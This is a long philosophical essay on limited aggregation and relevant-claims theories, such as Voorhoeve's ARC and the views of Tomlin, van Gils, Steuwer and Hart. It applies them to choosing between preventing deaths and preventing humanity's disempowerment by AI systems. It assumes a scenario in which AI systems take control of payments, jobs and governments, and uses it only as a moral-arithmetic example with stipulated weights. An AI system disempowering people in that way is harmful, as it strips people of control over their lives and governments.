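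The same reasoning counts strongly against disempowerment. The systems that control Daniel's payments are accountable to nobody, so republicans would object to his situation even if they had accepted a far more restrictive lockdown. But unchecked power comes in degrees, and Oberman says that even unregulated driving might involve a little of it. Being dominated gives Daniel a complaint, but whether that complaint counts against a death still depends on how much the domination harms him over his life.

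## Adding up the claims that count

Once a form of disempowerment counts against death, ARC tells us to add. Suppose that every person on one side would die, every person on the other would lose the same thing to disempowerment, and we know all this for certain. If N people face disempowerment and D people face death, and *w* is again the weight of a disempowerment claim beside a death claim's 1, the governments should prevent the disempowerment when

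N × *w* > D.

The break-even number of deaths is N × *w*. The governments should prevent the disempowerment if fewer people than that would die, and save the lives if more would.

### Eight billion people

If AI systems took control everywhere at once, about 8 billion people would be disempowered. Their claims would outweigh anything under 8 million deaths at *w* = 0.001, and anything under 800 million at *w* = 0.1. If disempowerment is irrelevant to death, their claims wouldn't outweigh even one death.

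The break-even number is still 8 billion × *w* if we count each person only once. Anyone who would die is also one of the 8 billion, and would presumably rather be disempowered than dead, so she has a claim of 1 − *w* to the policy that keeps her alive. Everyone else has a claim of *w* to the other policy. We then compare (8 billion − D) × *w* with D × (1 − *w*), and D × *w* cancels from both sides.

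Suppose the other threat would kill a million people. The combined claims of the 8 billion outweigh the claims of the million if *w* is above 0.000125, which on the worksheet's figures is less than three days of good life each. Even if the worksheet's figure of 0.3 for Ines is two thousand times too high, the governments should still spare the 8 billion. But if we are wrong that her claim is relevant, they should save the million.

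The exact weight of dependence matters more when the other threat is far deadlier. If that threat would kill 500 million people, preventing it takes priority when dependence has a weight of 0.05, because 8 billion such claims equal 400 million deaths. At a weight of 0.07, the claims equal 560 million deaths and preventing dependence takes priority, but nobody knows the weight precisely enough to choose between these two values.

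The worksheet also leaves out the extra strength ARC gives to the claims of people who would end up worse off. One simple way to include it is to take the square root of each person's lifetime total of good years before comparing. Ines's weight then falls from 0.3 to 0.24 and Marta's from 0.01 to 0.0075. If all 8 billion were in Marta's position and their claims counted, the break-even number would fall from 80 million deaths to 60 million. Lazar suggests in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that we might also discount the interests of people who are responsible for their own plight. Some of the 8 billion will have built or sold the AI systems, but probably too few to change the total much.

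### Can a relevant claim weigh almost nothing?

Lazar uses a version of Voorhoeve's test to decide which interests count, then weighs them mainly by how much well-being is at stake. A claim can fail the test even if a lot of well-being is at stake. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, says that a much stronger claim "disables" an irrelevant one rather than outweighing it. A disabled claim gives us no reason to act in that choice, and a billion more claims like it would give us no reason either.

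Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses a model that shows how much weight a claim can lose in this way. Two cases of paraplegia match one death, two lost limbs match one case of paraplegia, and two lost fingers match one lost limb. Multiplying these rates, eight lost fingers match one death. But Hart also assumes that lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death. Eight billion lost fingers would match a billion deaths if they counted, but because they don't, we should save one life rather than eight billion fingers.

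Voorhoeve writes that relevant claims "cannot differ tremendously in strength" from the strongest claim against them, which suggests that a claim weighing only a thousandth as much as a death would not be relevant when competing with one. He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. This is consistent with the first statement, because it only requires each case to weigh more than 0.001 times as much as a death, and a weight of 0.3 would do.

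A weight of exactly 0.001, however, corresponds to losing 22 good days, and nobody may let a stranger die to avoid that. ARC uses the same measure of strength to decide whether a claim counts and how much it adds, so a claim this weak should fail the test for counting. The break-even number of 8 million therefore cannot apply on Voorhoeve's version. It could apply on Liao and Lim's fixed threshold, which counts claims as weak as a week of bad flu.

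The contented Ines loses only 0.02 of well-being a year, and her claim passes Voorhoeve's test only if we include the value of choice. If her lost choices count in that test, they should also make her claim weigh more than 0.02 in the sum, though we don't know how much more. Otherwise we would treat those choices as important enough to compete with a life but give them no weight when we add up the claims.

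### Weights that fade

A sharp line between relevant and irrelevant claims has drastic effects when 8 billion people have claims close to it. Suppose that claims at or below 0.05 of a death are irrelevant. If each person's claim is 0.05, the 8 billion together can't outweigh one death, but if each is 0.051, they outweigh any number of deaths below 408 million. A slightly stricter rule about which jobs people may take could raise each claim by that much.

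Alec Walen has proposed a way to avoid this jump. According to Mann, Walen argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* (2020) that a claim may lose weight gradually as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, until it has no weight and is irrelevant. A headache would then have some weight against either a lost fingertip or a whole lost finger, but more against the fingertip.

To see what this does to the example, we need a particular function. The one here is only an illustration and isn't Walen's. Let *s* be the strength of a claim as a fraction of a death claim. Above 0.05, its weight is

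*w* = *s* × (*s* − 0.05) / 0.95,

and at or below 0.05 its weight is zero. A death claim keeps its full weight of 1. An unhappy Ines has a strength of 0.3, so her weight is 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.08.

| Strength of each claim | Break-even deaths with a sharp line | Break-even deaths with fading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 billion | 632 million |
| 0.1 | 800 million | 42 million |
| 0.06 | 480 million | 5 million |
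| 0.051 | 408 million | 430,000 |
| 0.05 or less | None | None |

Fading removes most of the jump, so officials who misjudge a claim close to the line are no longer wrong by hundreds of millions of lives. Fading also allows a relevant claim to weigh less than a thousandth of a death, as the claims of strength 0.06 do.

On the other hand, the result now depends on the shape of the curve, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which shape is right. If we square the fraction (*s* − 0.05) / 0.95, the break-even number for claims of strength 0.1 falls from 42 million to about 2 million. Even with a sharp line, we need to know how strong a claim is and where the line lies, but with fading we also need to know how quickly weight disappears above the line, and our intuitions about headaches and paraplegia are very little help with that.

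For the threat that would kill a million people, fading makes almost no difference. The claims of the 8 billion still outweigh those of the million as long as they are stronger than about 0.052, so the two methods give different results only for claims between 0.05 and 0.052.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, mentions a variation in which weaker claims lose weight faster than in proportion to their size but always remain relevant. For example, each claim's weight could be the square of its strength. Marta's claim would then weigh 0.0001, and 8 billion like it would equal 800,000 deaths. If a mild headache costs a tenth of a good day, 8 billion headaches would equal about a sixth of one death. With the people now alive, this gives the answer most of us want about headaches without a cutoff for relevance. But it gives up the principle that no number of headaches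 can outweigh a death, because about 50 billion would.

### From death to a headache in small steps

Fading does little to answer Norcross's argument that a chain of small steps leads from death to headaches, because each step involves only neighbouring harms, which are close enough in strength to lose little weight against each other.

We can build such a chain from the worksheet's figures. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the competing claim. Ten million cases of subjection (total weight 3 million) outweigh a million deaths, a hundred million cases of dependence (5 million) outweigh the subjection, and a billion cases of political disempowerment (10 million) outweigh the dependence. We could extend the chain to people who lose their say over local traffic rules, and finally to people who wait an afternoon for a system's permission to repaint a front door.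 If each step is right and the verdicts carry over from one step to the next, enough of these waits outweigh the million deaths.

Too few people are alive to take the chain that far. If each headache takes away a tenth of a good day, 8 billion headaches take away as many good years as about 36,500 people would lose by dying at twenty. That is well short of a million deaths, but most people would refuse to let even one person die to prevent the headaches.

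Breaking the chain at a single step is difficult. Norcross points out that if anything worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches, then one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of them. A break higher up, perhaps between death and severe mutilation, is more plausible, but it is incompatible with limited aggregation, which allows enough mutilations to outweigh a death.

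Its defenders can instead accept every step and deny that the verdicts are transitive. On Mann's account of moral reasons, a person's claim gives us a reason to choose one option rather than a particular alternative. Marta's claim is a reason to prevent political disempowerment rather than dependence, but not to prevent it rather than deaths. If this is right, we can't infer how the two ends of the chain compare from the verdicts at each step.

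Norcross finds one consequence of this hard to accept. Suppose you can save one person's life, save a thousand people from losing both arms, or save a million people from breaking a leg. Each option loses to one of the others, so suppose you may choose any of them. You set off to save the life, but then a tree falls and blocks the way to the people who would break a leg. You must now turn round and save the thousand people from losing their arms, because an option you weren't going to take is gone. Kelleher replies that the same thing happens in the Scrabble analogy without seeming strange. If Bill leaves the tournament just as you are about to bet on Anne, you should switch to Clara.

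ARC would have required you to save the arms from the start, because Voorhoeve measures each claim against the strongest one among all the options. But governments that followed ARC might have to investigate whether they could prevent a million deaths, even if they knew they would not choose to. Voorhoeve says that in the spare-room case you should likewise check whether your acquaintance has asked to stay, even if you would turn him down.

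Defenders can also distinguish between which outcome is worse and what we ought to do. *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) describes the core idea of limited aggregation as the view that strong claims can forbid us to bring about the best outcome, and quotes Voorhoeve's admission that ARC will sometimes "have costs in terms of impersonal goodness". That loss is easy to accept when the weaker claims are headaches. But 8 billion people in Marta's position would together lose as much as 80 million people lose by dying at twenty. If Marta's claim is irrelevant, the governments should accept that whole loss to save one person. Someone who can't believe this has a reason to reconsider whether Marta's claim is relevant, or to accept pure aggregation.

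Norcross adds that we already seem to trade lives for small benefits. Raising a speed limit makes many journeys more convenient and kills a few people, yet it is sometimes reasonable. Defenders of relevance usually answer that each driver accepts only a tiny risk of death, so their answer depends on how they treat risk.

### Estimating the weight

One way to estimate *w* is to ask people about trade-offs within their own lives, as Singer does for quadriplegia. If someone is indifferent between sixty years of subjection and 42 years of freedom, *w* is 0.3 for them. Another way is to ask, as Luptakova and Voorhoeve did about illnesses, how many people officials would have to spare from subjection for this to matter as much as saving one life. If the answer is twenty, *w* is 0.05.

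These methods can give different results. In a 1996 paper that Voorhoeve cites, Ubel and colleagues reported that the values people place on health conditions are inconsistent with their choices about rationing care. The second method also fails to separate weight from relevance. A respondent who says that no number would be enough may think that each person loses a great deal, but that the loss is still irrelevant when compared with a death. Researchers would have to ask whether any number could be enough before asking for the number.

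Estimates of the harm from losing autonomy are weaker than those for illness because nobody has lived for sixty years under a system like the one that controls Ines. Researchers could interview long-term prisoners or people who grew up in police states, but many of them also suffered violence and poverty, and those harms would be hard to separate from the loss of control. Interviewers would also have to decide how far to trust the answers of people who had stopped minding that loss.

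Marta's weight is even harder to estimate. If it is 0.01, she should be willing to die about seven months earlier to live in a self-governing country. Many people might say they wouldn't give up any time, but it would be hard to tell those who mean it from those who would give up three days. Across 8 billion people, three days each is equivalent to more than a million deaths.

For subjection, a range may be more useful than a single estimate. The worksheet's figures run from 0.02 if people are contented to 0.3 if they are not, which gives break-even numbers of 160 million and 2.4 billion deaths. If subjection is relevant and its weight lies in that range, the governments should prevent subjection when the other threat would kill fewer than 160 million people, and prevent the deaths when it would kill more than 2.4 billion. Between those numbers, they would need a better estimate of the weight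 than anyone has.

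## When each policy harms people in several ways

The break-even numbers work only when everyone a policy protects would otherwise lose the same thing, which is true of few real choices. A policy that prevents an AI-assisted epidemic may also protect some people from personal subjection, and a policy that keeps a billion people in control of their governments may also save some lives. Under ARC's fourth clause, we compare each claim with "the strongest competing claim", and in choices like these that phrase has two meanings.

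### Which claim sets the standard?

We test a claim against a stronger one, which Tomlin calls the anchoring claim. On the reading Tomlin names Anchor by Strength, the anchoring claim is the strongest claim anyone has in the choice, including people on the same side. On Anchor by Competition, it is the strongest claim on the opposing side. The two readings always agree when everyone on a side has the same claim, as in the usual examples, so the difference doesn't show up there.

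Tomlin's test cases involve deaths, severe impairments and mild impairments. We can replace the severe impairments with personal subjection and the mild ones with political disempowerment. Suppose that subjection counts against death, and that political disempowerment counts against subjection but not against death. Suppose also that ten claims of one kind only just outweigh one claim of the next kind up. Weights of 0.1001 for subjection and 0.0101 for political disempowerment fit these assumptions, though the worksheet's figure for subjection is higher.

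Policy A would keep a hundred people from political disempowerment, and policy B would keep ten people from subjection. The hundred claims have a total weight of 1.01 and the ten have a total of 1.001, so policy A is favored. Then an analyst discovers that policy A would also save a man's life. On Anchor by Strength, his claim is now the strongest, so the hundred other claims on his side stop counting. His claim has a weight of 1, which is less than the 1.001 for the ten claims against subjection. The governments should therefore switch to policy B and let him die, although they would have chosen policy A if they had not known about him. In Tomlin's version, a lifeboat crew reports that the group it is heading for includes a dying person, and its ethics adviser orders it to turn around.

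This verdict violates Tomlin's Principle of Addition, under which adding a claim to one side without changing anything else cannot make that side a worse choice. An official who preferred policy B would have a reason to publicise the life that policy A would save.

Anchor by Competition avoids this problem, but it can let one person's claim decide the choice while ignoring a billion equal claims on the other side. Suppose policy A would save one man's life and policy B would keep ten people from subjection, and policy B narrowly wins. It then turns out that policy A would also keep one woman from political disempowerment, while policy B would do the same for a billion people. The woman's claim counts because the strongest claims opposing it are against subjection, but the billion claims don't count because they are opposed by the man's claim against death. The totals are 1.0101 for policy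 A and 1.001 for policy B, so under this view the governments should switch to policy A.

This violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires us to give equally strong claims equal weight in deciding which group to help. Under Anchor by Competition, a weaker claim can even count when a stronger one doesn't. If the billion faced dependence instead, and dependence didn't count against death, the woman's milder loss would still count and their dependence still wouldn't. Mann has nevertheless defended this reading of ARC.

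Defenders of relevance often explain surprising verdicts as respect for the person with the most at stake. Tomlin thinks that explanation fails here. We don't respect a dying man by treating him as a "moral repellent" from the policy that would save him. And if we can respectfully let him die for the sake of ten people, it is hard to see why we couldn't do so for the same ten and a billion others.

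Tomlin also tries a rule that once one claim counts, every claim at least as strong counts too. Suppose the governments can either save a dying man or keep a great many people from political disempowerment. They should save him. But if the policy that saves him would also keep one woman from political disempowerment, her claim counts, because the competing claims are no stronger than hers. The claims of the great many then count as well and together outweigh the claims on the man's side, so adding a minor claim in favor of saving him leads to his death.

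Tomlin suspects that no anchoring rule can satisfy both principles. If a claim sets the standard only for opposing claims, equal claims on different sides will face different standards. If one claim sets the standard for all claims, adding it can disqualify claims on its own side. Tomlin had been prepared to accept the relevance view but gave it up because of these cases.

### Matching claims in order

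Both readings assume that a claim either counts in the whole choice or doesn't count at all. Victor Tadros drops this assumption. On his view, which he calls local relevance, a claim that is too weak to count against a death can still count against weaker claims on the same side as the death. In *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (2019), van Gils turns the idea into a procedure:

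1. Find the strongest kind of claim in the choice. If both sides have claims of that kind, pair them off one for one and set the pairs aside.
2. If one side has some left over, look for claims on the other side that are relevant to them. If there are none, or too few to outweigh them, choose the side with the stronger claims.
3. If the opposing claims do outweigh them, set the stronger claims aside together with just enough of the opposing claims to match them.
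4. Repeat with whatever remains. If only one side has claims left, choose that side. If neither has, neither side has the better case.

Suppose policy A would save one man's life and keep a hundred people from political disempowerment, while policy B would keep ten people from subjection. The man's claim is the strongest, but the ten claims against subjection together outweigh it. We set his claim aside along with almost all of theirs, which leaves policy B with about a hundredth of one claim against subjection. The hundred political claims easily outweigh that, so policy A wins, as it also does without the man's claim.

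With the billion people, the first round has the same result. The woman's claim then outweighs the hundredth of a claim on the other side, but a billion claims like hers outweigh what is left of it, so Policy B correctly wins.

The leftover hundredth is itself a problem. On the view Van Gils prefers, a weaker claim has to be relevant only to the part of the opposing claim that remains, not to the whole of it. If claims against subjection had matched all but a thousandth of a death, a claim like Marta's might then count against the remainder and decide whether someone lives. With millions of people on each side, the claims will hardly ever match exactly, so governments would often face this problem.

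Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* accepts this kind of matching but adds a veto. The resulting view, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, also balances claims from the strongest down, and only against claims relevant to them. But a person with a strong claim may veto any kind of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if counting it would mean that we fail to save her. Steuwer argues that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we don't save. We can tell a dying man that we are preventing many cases of paraplegia instead, but not that we are preventing headaches.

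Suppose policy A would save one man's life and keep one person from subjection, while policy B would keep ten people from subjection and eleven from political disempowerment. On van Gils's procedure, the claims of the ten match the man's claim, and the claims of the eleven outweigh that of the one person policy A would keep from subjection, so policy B wins. The man then dies because of the claims of eleven people in Marta's position. On Steuwer's view, he can veto those claims, so policy A wins.

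The veto removes every claim of the same kind on both sides, so equal claims get equal treatment. The dying man gains nothing by using it when he would lose anyway, so policy B still wins in the case of the billion. He also wouldn't use it against weaker claims on his own side, which Steuwer calls his "allies", so he no longer harms the hundred people by joining them.

Steuwer's view also has the surprising result that adding one saved life to each policy can change which policy wins. Suppose policy A would save one life and prevent eleven cases of political disempowerment, while policy B would prevent eleven cases of subjection. Policy A wins, because ten cases of subjection match the death and the political claims outweigh the eleventh. If each policy would also save one more life, policy B wins instead, because the person B would save can veto the political claims that would otherwise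 make her lose. Steuwer accepts this reversal, since there is now someone to whom we couldn't justify counting those claims.

The reversal matters a good deal for AI policy, because almost all large policies save some lives. If each of two policies would save someone, then whenever political claims would change the result, a dying person on the losing side could veto them. So a billion people's loss of political control could never decide between two such policies, even if each would save exactly a million lives. Van Gils's procedure would pair off the deaths and let the billion people's loss decide, which seems the better answer. Kamm might well agree, since she would let the prevention of one paralysed leg settle which of two people to save.

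### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation has an unacceptable consequence. Hart restates the argument using deaths, paraplegia, and lost limbs and fingers, but it works equally well with disempowerment.

Suppose the governments can either save one dying man or keep a billion people from political disempowerment. They should save the man. Now suppose a hundred people facing subjection join the man's side, and ten join the billion's. Van Gils's procedure matches the ten with the death and lets the billion outweigh the hundred, so it implies that the governments should abandon the man. These additions make the man's side lose, even though it gained ten times as many claims of the same strength as the other side did. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can have this consequence.

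The procedure goes wrong because it matches the ten against the death instead of pairing them with ten of the hundred. Van Gils considers letting the person with the strongest claim choose the order of matching, and the dying man would choose to have the ten paired with ten of the hundred. Hart proposes a general rule, Match by Closeness, which matches each claim, where possible, with the relevant claims nearest to it in strength. The ten then cancel ten of the hundred, no relevant claim is left to set against the man's, and his side wins. Hart thinks this matching is also easier to justify to the people who lose. It is better to tell someone that we couldn't spare her because we were sparing others the same fate than because we were sparing them something much milder.

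But avoiding that consequence leads to Horton's other one. Suppose the governments face two separate choices. In the first, they can save the man or protect the ten people facing subjection, and they should choose the ten. In the second, they can protect the hundred from subjection or the billion from political disempowerment, and they should choose the billion. Then a treaty ties the choices together, so that the governments must help either the man and the hundred or the ten and the billion. By Hart's rule they should help the man and the hundred, even though each lost in the separate choices. This violates what Hart calls Weak Additivity, the principle that the winners of two separate choices should still win when we combine them against the two losers.

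Hart shows that limited aggregation can't satisfy Weak Additivity, whatever order of matching it uses. With the earlier pairs, the principle favoured the ten and the billion. But if we pair the same people differently, limited aggregation favours the man over the billion and the hundred over the ten, so Weak Additivity favours the man and the hundred. A view that accepts all four pairwise verdicts has to reject Weak Additivity, because the principle then supports both sides of the same choice.

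Such a reversal may be less serious than it sounds. One bookend is worth little without the other, and a football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team whose players understand each other. Hart argues that claims interact too, because whether a claim counts depends on the claims opposing it. Van Gils similarly accuses Horton of a fallacy of composition. But Hart doesn't excuse every reversal. If one side gains a hundred claims and the other gains ten of the same strength, the first addition is better in one respect and worse in none, so switching away from the side that gained it ignores something that matters. If one side gains more claims and the other gains stronger ones, neither addition is better in every respect.

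Horton imagines someone standing between two pairs of buttons, where each button saves a different group. If his arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, he faces two choices, but if they are slightly longer, he faces one. Whom he should save therefore seems to depend on the length of his arms. Hart replies that, regardless of reach or timing, the person faces a single choice only if pressing one button limits which of the others he can press.

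By the same test, two laws are two choices if a parliament can pass or reject each independently, even if it votes on both the same afternoon. A treaty that it must accept or reject as a whole is one choice. The test is clear enough to apply, but it gives considerable power to whoever drafts the treaty, who could tie two questions together and so change which people the governments ought to help.

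The table applies five rules to the mixed choices above, using the same weights. "Political" stands for cases of political disempowerment.

| Policy A prevents | Policy B prevents | Anchor by Strength | Anchor by Competition | Van Gils | Steuwer | Hart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 100 political | 10 subjection | B | A | A | A | A |
| 1 death, 1 political | 10 subjection, 1 billion political | B | A | B | B | B |
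| 1 death, 1 subjection | 10 subjection, 11 political | A | A | B | A | A |
| 2 deaths, 11 political | 1 death, 11 subjection | B | B | A | B | A |
| 1 death, 100 subjection | 10 subjection, 1 billion political | A | A | B | A | A |

Hart's rule avoids the verdicts that Tomlin and Horton find absurd. Under this rule, one person dying on each side isn't enough to exclude all political claims.

Liao and Lim's Threshold Approach avoids these problems in another way. Whether a claim counts against deaths and subjection depends on a fixed line, and adding people to either side can't change that. Hart's proof also requires a kind of claim that counts against subjection but not against death. If subjection is above the line, no such claim exists, since political disempowerment counts against both if it is also above the line and against neither if it is below. So the approach has to give up a combination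 of judgements that seemed reasonable, because either enough people like Marta outweigh a death or a billion of them can't outweigh one Ines.

### A policy nobody would choose

In the earlier choice between preventing a million deaths, ten million cases of subjection or a billion cases of political disempowerment, ARC's verdict on whether to prevent the subjection or the disempowerment depended on whether the governments could prevent the deaths, even though they would let the million die either way. Norcross, Parfit and Halstead treat this pattern as a decisive reason to reject ARC. Part of the objection, as Voorhoeve presents it, is that respect for what the dying stand to lose might be expected to make us save them, so it is strange that it instead leads us to help Ines rather than Marta while saving none of the dying.

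Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. In the spare-room case, you can respect your promise to your acquaintance without keeping it, because the promise still rules out leaving the room empty. A claim to life likewise matters partly because of the alternatives it rules out.

The reply shows that an option we reject can reasonably affect what else we may do. But your promise restricts only you, the person who made it, whereas the billion people lose their protection without having promised anything. Privitera argues that ARC's cyclical pattern of choices causes two problems that Voorhoeve doesn't solve, and adds that the rule could sometimes require people to bear unnecessary burdens.

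When the groups include people facing different harms, adding a third policy can lead to a worse choice even without a cycle. In a case adapted from Mann, policy A would save one life and policy B would keep 1,000 people from subjection. Policy C would keep 999 people from subjection and a million from political disempowerment. Policy C is better than B, because it protects a million more people from disempowerment and allows only one more case of subjection. It is also better than A, because 999 cases of subjection outweigh a death even before we count the political claims. But as Mann interprets Voorhoeve's rule for three or more options, the life that policy A could save makes the political claims irrelevant to the whole choice. The rule then selects B, because B prevents one more case of subjection than C.

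Mann thinks respect for the dying person requires only that we not count those claims against *that person*. They can still count when we compare B with C. So we should compare policies in pairs and, if one beats every other, choose it.

Comparing options in pairs also helps when one is catastrophic, as could easily happen in AI policy. Suppose policy A would save one man but leave a million other people politically disempowered. Policy B would let him die but keep the million in control. Policy C would kill everyone. By the worksheet's figures, a politically disempowered life is 99% as good as a free one, which happens to match the numbers in Mann's headache example.

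If we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to her, policy A satisfies a claim of 100 for the man and a claim of 99 for each of the million. Policy B satisfies a claim of 100 for each of the million. All of these are now claims to be saved from death, so they all count, and policy B satisfies the greater total, 100,000,000 to 99,000,100. The man dies to protect other people's say in government, and only because extinction was an option. When we compare A and B alone, each of the million has only political control at stake, which doesn't count against the man's life.

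Comparing policies in pairs isn't enough to choose one when each loses to another, as in the choice with the million deaths. Mann compares this with three boxers who have each won one fight and lost one. If one of them lost by a knockout, that seems a good reason not to make that boxer champion. We therefore look at each policy's worst defeat and measure the weight of its claims that count against the winner. With the earlier figures, saving the million loses to preventing subjection with a weight of 1 million in its favor. Preventing subjection loses to preventing political disempowerment with 3 million in its favor. Preventing political disempowerment loses to saving the million with nothing in its favor, because none of its claims count against death. Preventing subjection has the most weight in its favor in its worst defeat, so the governments should choose it.

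ARC gives the same verdict, so the billion still lose their protection because of deaths that nobody will prevent. Under Mann's rule, the third-option objection applies only to genuine cycles, but it still holds there.

### Strict and partial competition

Under ARC's second clause, two claims compete only if we can't satisfy both. Tomlin points out that most decisions about which treatments to provide are not like that. Imagine a hospital with $1 million. Two dying patients need operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can't treat everyone, but it could pay for one operation and half a billion pills, and any two people on its list could both get what they need. So, strictly speaking, ARC doesn't apply. Tomlin calls this "quasi-competition", and we can call it partial competition.

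Extending ARC by testing every claim against the strongest one on the list can exclude weaker claims without helping the person who has the strongest. Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient for almost nothing. It must spend the rest of its money either on a few people with severe impairments, who are very expensive to treat, or on a great many people with mild impairments, who are cheap to treat. The mild claims don't count against a death, so the hospital would have to treat the few, even though the dying patient will live however it spends the rest.

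Tomlin also considers allocating the budget through a series of contests, starting with the strongest claim. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. One life costs $500,000 to save, forty people with severe impairments cost $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 people with mild impairments cost $100 each. The hospital first compares the life with the twenty severe cases it could treat for the same money, and treats the twenty. It then compares each remaining severe case with 250 mild ones, and spends the other $500,000 on 5,000 mild cases. Half the budget has gone to people whose claims don't count against a death, and a patient who needed exactly that amount has died. Tomlin leaves open whether this is disrespectful to the patient, and found that other people's intuitions differed.

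For AI policy, we can pick one person from each side and ask whether any available policy would protect both. In the model case, the competition is strict because the governments can stop only one of the two threats. It can also be strict when a government chooses which of two research programmes to fund. But if a government divides its money between vaccines against engineered diseases and legal help for people whom automated agencies mistreat, it can protect some people of each kind, so the competition is partial.

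Self-government is harder to divide than medicine. A hospital can buy a pill for one person, but no one can restore political control to Marta alone, because its value to her depends on her neighbours having it too. Within a country, these claims must all be met or all be denied, so they compete strictly with the claims of people who would otherwise die if AI systems would save lives only on condition that they also run the government. Across many countries, the claims can be divided if some countries could keep control while others gave it up.

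A partial competition can also become strict if governments wait. While AI systems are still in development, a government can usually divide its effort between preventing deaths and keeping people in control. Once a single system runs both the hospitals and the ministries, the government may only be able to keep it running or shut it down, in which case the claim of every patient it keeps alive competes with the claim of every citizen it controls.

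## When deaths and disempowerment are only risks

So far, the governments have known exactly who would die and who would lose control. In practice, they would be choosing between risks of these harms. When someone might die, we can base her claim on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome or on what people actually suffer in the end.

Curran describes a case in which *ex ante* and *ex post* judgments differ. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine to survive. Exactly one of five other people will catch the disease, nobody knows which, and one dose each would protect them all. If we judge *ex ante*, by each person's prospects, Bernard has a claim against near-certain death and each of the others has a claim against a one-in-five chance of death, so his claim is about five times as strong as any of theirs. If we judge *ex post*, by what people end up suffering,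 one person dies either way, so the two sides' claims are equally strong.

### Arguments for each view

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) uses the example of mass vaccination to defend judging ex ante. In Francis's version, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but each child would run an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine. About a hundred children would die. If we judge ex post, their claims against death may make the other children's claims irrelevant, and we would then have to withhold the vaccine. Ex ante, the vaccine is worth the risk for every child, so no child has a claim against receiving it.

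Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, defends the ex post view with cases in which somebody is certain to die but we can't say who. Suppose a government has to release a hazard over either Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson would lose his leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people would die. Each Californian runs a risk no greater than many we accept when crossing a road, so Bob has by far the strongest claim ex ante. Otsuka still thinks the government should choose Florida, because a real person would die in California. According to Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Otsuka holds this even if a giant roulette wheel in the sky would pick the victim at random.

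An ex post view also needs a way to treat deaths that probably won't happen. Suppose a new flight path would save thousands of passengers time, at a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If her claim were as strong as a claim against certain death, using the flight path would be impermissible. Otsuka therefore discounts ex post claims by the improbability of the harm.

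*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives the most developed argument against relying on prospects. In its example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. The first would leave each boy with considerably impaired vision, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second would fully preserve one boy's sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight. Each boy's expected result from the second medicine is (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.825, so it gives both of them a better prospect than the first.

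However, Teresa gives extra weight to helping whoever is worse off, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew who would be the unlucky one, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if she would make the same choice whatever she learned, it is irrational to choose differently just because she hasn't learned it yet. They call this the Principle of Full Information. It conflicts with the *ex ante Pareto* principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any other option would.

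The Principle of Full Information would give Teresa no guidance if Adam were the only patient, because she would want the second medicine if he was going to be lucky and the first if he wasn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't object to going by Adam's prospects in that case, or in cases where everybody is sure to share the same fate.

### When everyone shares one fate

Suppose governments must choose between two AI policies. Policy A carries a 1% chance that everyone dies, and policy B carries a 10% chance that everyone is disempowered for life. Let *w* again be the weight of a disempowerment claim. Each person's expected loss is then 0.01 under policy A and 0.1 × *w* under policy B, so she prefers policy B if *w* is below 0.1.

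On the worksheet's figures, people facing political disempowerment (0.01) or dependence (0.05) would prefer policy B. People facing subjection like the unhappy Ines's (0.3) would prefer policy A, with its 1% chance of death. Ines's grandmother would too, even though she has only eight years left, because she would lose 0.08 good years in expectation under policy A and 0.24 under policy B.

Under policy A, each person risks her own life to protect her own freedom, so nobody's claim competes with anybody else's. We don't need to ask whether disempowerment is relevant to death, because relevance limits what we may let one person suffer for the sake of others. Kamm's objection to trading one person's life for other people's benefits doesn't apply either.

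This agreement depends on everyone valuing control over their lives about equally. If *w* is 0.3 for Ines but 0.05 for her neighbour, she has a claim of 0.02 to policy A and he has a claim of 0.005 to policy B. Their claims then compete, but his is a quarter as strong as hers, so on most standards both would count and we could add them up.

The example also depends on the deaths coming all together or not at all. If each person ran an independent 1% risk, about 80 million of the world's 8 billion people would almost certainly die under policy A. Suppose policy B risks subjection, which has a weight of 0.3 and, as a strict follower of Kamm might hold, doesn't count against death. Everyone's prospects are still better under policy A. But governments with full information would choose policy B whether or not it would lead to subjection, because about 80 million people would otherwise die. The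 two ways of judging claims now lead to different choices, even though no one's personal risk has changed.

### A hundred million people at random

Suppose governments face two threats and can remove only one. The first has a 5% chance of killing 100 million of the 8 billion people alive, chosen at random. The second has a 5% chance of disempowering all 8 billion.

Ex ante, each person's risk of death is 0.05 × 100 million / 8 billion = 0.000625, or one in 1,600. Her expected loss from disempowerment is 0.05 × *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.0125. Ex post, if disempowerment is relevant to death, we compare 0.05 × 100 million with 0.05 × 8 billion × *w*, and these are also equal when *w* is 0.0125.

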